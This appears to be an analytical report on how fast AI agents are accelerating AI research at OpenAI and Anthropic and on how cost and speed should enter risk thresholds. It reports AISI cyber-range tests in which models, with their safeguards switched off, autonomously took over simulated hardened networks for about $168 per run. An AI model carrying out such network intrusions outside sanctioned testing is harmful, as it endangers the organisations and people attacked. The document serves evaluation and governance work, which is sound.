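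Agents can start other projects while they wait, so a company's total output can grow by more than 3.3 times if it has enough chips. The 3.3-times limit still applies to each line of research in which one experiment depends on the last. With more time to think, agents could shorten the waits by designing smaller experiments, catching bugs before a run starts and stopping unpromising runs early. Halving the waiting time would double the limit to 6.7.

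Work that agents can't speed up also limits what faster coding can achieve. A commenter on a LessWrong post by METR researcher Kwa considers a team that spends half its time on work other than coding. If each useful piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work, even instant coding can only double the team's useful output. A company that reports a much larger increase in code has either sped up the other work too or written less valuable code.

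### Agents and experiments share the same chips

Suppose the speed of research is the square root of the product of effective labour and experiment compute, all the labour comes from agents, and λ is 0.5. Research is then fastest when a company uses a third of its chips for agents and the rest for experiments. If half of the chips run agents, research proceeds at 96% of the best speed. This falls to 74% if agents get 5% of the chips, and to 50% if they get 90%. A company that also employs human researchers should give agents a smaller share, because people already provide some of the labour.

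The best way to divide chips between running AI models and running experiments depends on the research. In METR's NanoGPT test, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Experiments on larger models need far more chips.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how quickly chips can move between uses. In August 2026, the company restricted where its researchers could run its new Astra models, for security reasons. Over the next week, the number of graphics processors allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These figures exclude the chips that run coding agents, but they suggest that researchers quickly find another use for chips that become free. If so, giving more chips to agents means running fewer experiments.

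### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

The September post and OpenAI's November post with the same main title are unusually detailed about how an AI company uses its own agents. They value each researcher's daily use at the prices OpenAI charges customers:

| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | about $2,400 |
| Top tenth of researchers | over $7,000 | about $23,000 |

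Emberson reports the same pace of growth for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If all of that growth went into more copies of equally good agents, and λ were 0.5, the agents' effective labour would grow by about 41% a month. Some of it may instead have gone into longer conversations or more expensive models.

At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $2,400 pays for two working days of a person's time. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for a graphics processor, the same amount would rent 33 processors for 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so its agents may use far fewer chips than that.

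Until June 2026, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' total working time. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* gives this as 24.8 hours of agent time per human working day, summed over all agents running at once, including those started by other agents. A growing number of researchers run four or more at the same time. An hour in which an agent makes no progress counts as much as an hour in which it finds a serious bug, so the figure doesn't mean that agents do the work of 3.1 people.

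The success rates are better evidence of usefulness. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that agents complete 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. A 46% success rate suggests that the 50% time horizon on this work is around three hours or a little less. That is about a tenth of the 27 hours METR reported for public models on tasks with checkable answers, although the two measurements use different tasks and judge success differently.

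People also still direct much of the work. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

None of these figures measures how much faster OpenAI's research is going. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the work that is hardest to automate takes up more of researchers' time as everything else gets faster. It also says computing power may become a more important limit.

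### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring how fast the models improve avoids having to guess how much agent time is worth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

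Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the public evidence for this speedup is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

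METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The agents mostly help human researchers. They can't yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described early signs that this could change.

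Readers cannot verify much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster. Midway through the assessment, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety research and making its models more capable.

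The benchmark data alone are also consistent with a smaller acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results for public models could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic released its Mythos models, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Data from unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well, which would still be a large speedup. The cause of the speedup is more uncertain, because most of METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

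### How much labour a doubling requires

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

AI models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. Suppose each used to provide half of the progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, algorithms must improve three times as fast (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experiment compute doesn't change, tripling the rate takes nine times as much effective labour, since √9 = 3. With a overall acceleration due to AI of A, the formula is:

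increase in effective labour = (2A − 1)²

Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold increase under a range of assumptions. A faster pace uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate for today to about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report that AI increases their output about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's estimate, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them.

The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. An acceleration of 1.3 would need only 2.6 times as much labour, while an acceleration of 3 would need 25 times as much. Neither acceleration would surprise METR.

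Cotra stresses that a tenfold increase is like giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes, not a team of ten. If λ is 0.5, Anthropic would need 100 times as many researchers to get the same effect by hiring. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring would have been enough.

### How forecasting models treat copies, speed and compute

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence. The model divides coding into many tasks, and agents take over each task once they are capable enough. It assigns human coders and the chips that run agents to tasks in the most productive way. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones agents can't do limit overall coding output.

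The model raises total coding labour to the power λ (about 0.5 by default) and combines the result with experiment compute to calculate how many experiments the company can run. How much the company learns from them also depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments. Better algorithms lead to more capable agents, and the cycle repeats.

This model adds agents' extra speed to total labour before applying the penalty, so making every agent four times as fast has the same effect as running four times as many agents, and doubles effective labour. The formula with separate terms for speed and copies would show effective labour quadrupling. The model could therefore underestimate the benefit of faster agents, although a company would have to run fewer copies to get the extra speed.

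METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median forecast was that AI would do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. It came out in February, before the evidence from Anthropic.

That evidence also surprised the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, roughly 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

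Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that reached 1.7. In the median simulation, a "superhuman AI researcher" arrives in February 2027. This is an AI system that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecast becomes later if the simulations must also show an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, because that implies slower growth than most of those simulations had. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team now expects this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

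These dates depend heavily on the 1.7 figure, and the simulations that match it come from a model that gave it a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion. If AI has sped up progress by a factor of only 1.3, they kept the wrong simulations.

### Will experiment compute be the bottleneck?

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The researchers expected that even then, limited computing power for experiments would probably hold back progress, because finding better algorithms often requires expensive experiments.

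Small experiments may not be a good substitute for large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that the value of some of the most important algorithms is only apparent at larger scales. If so, a company with unlimited labour and a fixed number of chips would soon run out of useful things to test.

Sceptics of the bottleneck point out that the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, and research remained productive throughout. This makes it less likely that labour and computing power are useful together only in a narrow range of proportions. One reply is that the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models matters more. This number hardly grew, because the largest models grew too.

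The Anthropic result is newer evidence against a strict bottleneck, because progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Davidson notes that faster growth in hiring or in experiment compute, which is separate from training compute, could explain part of the speedup. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of several bottlenecks.

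Davidson concludes that the result counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. A standard formula from economics shows why. Let L be effective labour and K experiment compute, both relative to their starting levels:

research speed = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well labour can replace experiments. When ρ is close to zero, the formula becomes the square root of L × K, as in Cotra's calculation. When ρ is negative, there is a ceiling that no amount of labour can break through. With K held at 1, the results are:

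| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Cotra infers that Anthropic's algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. That is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 2 on the speedup, but it is compatible with a ceiling of 4 or no ceiling. With ten times as much labour, algorithms would improve 2.3 times as fast as before under a ceiling of 4 and 3.2 times as fast without a ceiling, and METR's data are too imprecise to distinguish between the two. With a hundred times as much labour, a company without a ceiling would be moving three times as fast as one with a ceiling of 4.

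## Cost and speed in risk thresholds

AI companies have promised stronger safeguards for models that develop certain dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or automating AI research. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called a risk threshold. A model that fails a test with a budget of $100 may pass with $10,000, so a claim that it cannot do something dangerous is incomplete unless it includes the test budget. Some laws avoid testing by setting the threshold in training compute, but this measure leaves out what users spend after training.

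### How testers check a threshold

Evaluators can't safely test an attack on a real company, so they build a stand-in, such as a simulated company network. They usually switch off the safeguards that would make the model refuse. Then they choose a scaffold, a token budget and a number of attempts, run the agent, and decide whether the results are close enough to the threshold to require action.

A single success shows that an agent has the ability at that budget, but a failure shows only that this setup didn't succeed with that much money. The number of attempts matters as well as the budget for each one. If an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt, testers who make 12 attempts have a 54% chance of seeing only failures. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of getting in at least once.

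An informative clearance would therefore read something like "no success in 12 attempts with this scaffold, at up to 50 million tokens each". This is weaker than "cannot", but a reader can compare it with what an attacker might do.

### Which budget to use

Testers can spend as much as they can afford. This gives them the best chance of finding out what the model can do, but the spending limit then depends on their finances rather than on the danger. A small institute may clear a model that a criminal group could get more out of by spending more. A rich company may discover an ability that costs $1 million per use and restrict a model that few people would misuse at that price.

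Giving the test the same budget as a plausible attacker avoids both problems if the testers guess the attacker correctly. A criminal who cares only about money should be willing to pay up to the expected gain. If a break-in is worth $200,000 and each attempt has a 5% chance of success, any attempt that costs less than $10,000 is worth making. But testers rarely know what a break-in is worth, and a budget that fits a criminal gang is far too small for a government.

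The testers can also measure success at several affordable budgets and extrapolate the curve. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time with $10, 20% with $100 and 30% with $1,000, a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts 50% with $100,000. But if the agent's success rate has already levelled off at 30%, the testers will have raised a false alarm.

The opposite error is more dangerous. In AISI's July study, no model completed the simulated attack called The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a curve of completed attacks would have been flat at zero up to that point. Counting partial progress helps. The Decoder describes the attack as having 32 steps, and an agent that completes 10 with a small budget and 20 with a larger one is plainly improving, even though it fails both times.

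### The December 2026 cyber-range test

In December, AISI reported its results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent has to attack by itself. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this one has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median cost and time:

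| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Several conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, and that the range was smaller than most corporate networks and had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began much like an attacker who already has a foothold, though they had no login details.

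The result is therefore strong evidence that these models can take over a hardened network from the inside when nobody is responding. It is much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside or stay hidden. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside.

Some conditions made the test harder, since the models had no internet access and a small network has fewer ways in. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so failing every attempt shows only that a model did not succeed within the limits of this test.

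### What the dollar figure adds

A pass shows that an attack is possible, and the price helps show how many people could afford the attack and how often they could repeat it. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $168 pays for 67 minutes of skilled work.

The cost of a success depends on the success rate as well as the price per run. If one run in 100 succeeded, a success would cost $16,800. Twelve successes in a row make such a low rate very unlikely here, but they don't prove that the agent always succeeds. An agent with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. Even at 78%, a success on this range would cost only about $215, if the average run costs about as much as the median one.

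AISI has published such prices before. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved one difficult challenge in 10 minutes and 22 seconds for $1.73. It was a single puzzle about decoding a program, so the hundredfold difference in price doesn't mean attacks have become more expensive.

The most widely quoted Zero Energy run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It was the fastest of the 12 runs, and an attacker should budget about three times as much, or $168. A real attack would cost even more, because the $168 covers only the model. Someone would also have to choose the target, obtain a model without working safeguards, and make use of whatever the agent finds.

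The median cost fell by 61% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI cut its list prices by 20% to 60%, depending on the kind of token. If AISI used those prices, a large part of the saving could come from the price cut rather than from the model getting better at attacks, though an attacker would pay less either way.

Elapsed time matters too, because a real company may notice the intrusion. Suppose a security team would find and remove the agent after ten hours. The median run, which takes 15.4 hours, would then fail. If the model's writing takes up half of that time, a service that writes eight times as fast would cut the run to 8.7 hours, and the attack would succeed. The faster run would cost about $500 at three times the price per token. A test without defenders has no such deadline, so it can't measure how much danger the extra speed adds.

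### Why a clearance expires

If an ability costs $1 million to elicit today and prices fall tenfold a year, it will cost $100,000 after one year and $10,000 after two. Testers who dismissed it because no likely attacker had $1 million would need to reassess it well before the two years are up. The formula for when a task becomes affordable, t = ln k / ln f, also gives the time until an attacker can afford the ability, if k is today's cost divided by the attacker's budget.

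For an attacker with $10,000, k is 100. The wait is 22 months if prices fall 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, but almost nine years at Zhu's rate of 1.7-fold a year. Testers usually don't know today's cost, only that the agent failed at every budget they tried. If the largest budget was $10,000 and the attacker also has $10,000, the clearance has no margin and could be out of date after the next price cut. If they tested up to $100,000, the margin is one year if prices fall tenfold a year.

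Those price trends mostly reflect new models replacing old ones, and new models should get their own tests. But the cost of using a single model can also drop suddenly, as it did when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna and when a better scaffold reduced the cost of running GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A company that retests only when it trains a new model would miss both kinds of drop. Large price cuts, faster service, better scaffolds and the passage of time are reasons to repeat a test.

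Released weights need a larger margin. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with enough hardware can run it, and the company can't withdraw it or add safeguards after a bad retest. The test before release therefore has to cover later years too. If likely attackers can spend $10,000 and the cost of getting the same work out of the same weights halves every year, testers would need a budget of $320,000 (10,000 × 2⁵) to cover five years.

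Five years may be longer than necessary, because an old model adds little danger once better ones are freely available. The Decoder reports that open-weight models now match the cyber performance of leading models from about four months earlier, although the gap was about seven months on a cyber range called The Last Ones. On that range, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, and a run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. The same number of tokens from DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, but that doesn't mean it performed as well.

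The short lag also limits what a company gains by restricting access to a closed model. If the lag holds, the restriction keeps the ability away from most attackers for months rather than years. Defenders still need to repair weaknesses, but they can use that time to do it.

### How company frameworks treat cost and speed

Anthropic's policy includes both cost and speed in its threshold for automated AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a company can meet the threshold in two ways, one of which is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers "at competitive cost". A model that could do all of their work at ten times the cost of employing them would not qualify, but a tenfold price cut could make it meet the threshold with no change in ability.

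The other way is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. This is harder than doubling researchers' productivity, since progress also depends on compute. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Under this test, expensive agents count as much as cheap ones if they speed up progress equally.

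On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The policy allows this because it applies when the company either observes or expects a doubling. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covered only that model, while the filing considered the direction of the company's research as a whole.

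The earlier record shows why Anthropic might not want to wait for measurements. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration below a factor of two. Zinner notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Benchmarks reveal faster research only after it has produced better models, so a company that waits for a clear doubling acts late. If a company acts on expectations instead, outsiders have little to check. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment of the company's research speed.

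OpenAI's definition of Critical, its highest threshold for cyberattacks, includes neither cost nor speed. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. An attack would count whether it cost $168 or $1 million.

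OpenAI also treated GPT-6 Astra cautiously because it could not rule out the Critical level. This standard makes the test budget more important, because a model's failure on a cheap test doesn't rule out much. A company that wants to show that a strong model is below the level has to spend enough for a failure to be convincing evidence. OpenAI later concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra did reach the Critical level, and AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with that rating.

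The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a speed threshold for AI research. A model reaches the Critical level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A company moving twice as fast as before would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's framework also has a lower level, based on how much a model helps each researcher.

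Google DeepMind included cost in two risk thresholds in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. One cyber threshold was a tenfold or greater reduction in the resources needed for a high-impact attack. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, or $3,000 at $150 an hour, so a successful AI attack would have to cost no more than $300 to achieve that reduction. At $85 per run, an agent would need to succeed at least about 28% of the time, excluding the cost of human supervision. A threshold for AI research required a model to be able to automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, so this wording may no longer apply.

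### Why training-compute thresholds miss spending at use

Some laws set thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP, along with a threshold for the company's revenue. Regulators can apply these thresholds without running the model or testing its abilities, and only a small number of systems meet them. This approach worked reasonably well while models improved mainly through more training.

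Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that this link is weakening because a model can also improve by using more compute when it runs. He made the same case earlier that year in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much compute on a task and performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The law would count only the 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, which is below both thresholds.

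The size of the effect is uncertain. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference compute can be worth 3 to 10 times as much training compute. At that rate, 10,000 times as much inference compute would be worth 81 to 10,000 times as much training compute, and Ord's model would perform like one trained with between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ FLOP. The low end is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The gains can also stop early, since many methods plateau.

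Spending heavily on inference becomes practical for a few important tasks long before it is practical for general use. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 10,000 times the compute costs $100. Somebody trying to break into a bank could easily pay that, but a company answering a million questions a day at that price would spend $100 million a day.

Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon these thresholds. Models with the most training also gain from extra inference compute, so the most capable systems will probably still exceed them. One remedy is to add a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to reason at length, though this would complicate the rule. Another is to test what models can do with large amounts of inference compute. Ord points out that the EU can already designate a model based on its abilities, and that the code of practice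 for its law tells developers to account for inference compute. California's law, as passed, doesn't allow a threshold based on ability.

A company can spend heavily on running one model to produce training data for the next, and the compute this uses counts towards the EU's training-compute threshold. But the duties apply only once the company puts the new model on the EU market, so a powerful model used only inside the company may go unnoticed.

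### If a state can pay any price

A government can spend far more than $1 million on an attack. One could therefore argue that tests for the worst case should ignore cost, because somebody could afford any ability that money can unlock. This argument is good when a single use would be a catastrophe. If a model could design a weapon that kills millions of people, it would matter little whether the design cost $1,000 or $1 million.

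Many other harms grow with the number of attacks. A budget of $1 million pays for one attack at $1 million, 100 attacks at $10,000 or nearly 6,000 attempts at $168. Lower prices also let more groups afford attacks. A state can already hire skilled people, and $1 million buys more than three years of full-time work at $150 an hour, so an AI attack at that price may add little to what it can already do. A small gang that couldn't hire those people gains far more from an attack that costs a few hundred dollars.

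Ord's analysis supports both positions. If a model needs 100 times as much compute per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, which limits how much harm it can do at scale. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he also predicted that the strongest abilities would go to those who can pay. But an attacker who needs only a few answers, such as how to obtain a biological weapon, can afford the extra compute, so more models become dangerous when used by such an attacker.

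Testers can address both concerns by publishing the largest budget at which the agent still failed and the smallest at which it succeeded reliably. For GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the smallest reliable budget must be higher than the median of $168, because a cap at that level would have cut off about half of the runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the useful number would be how much AISI let it spend before counting an attempt as a failure.
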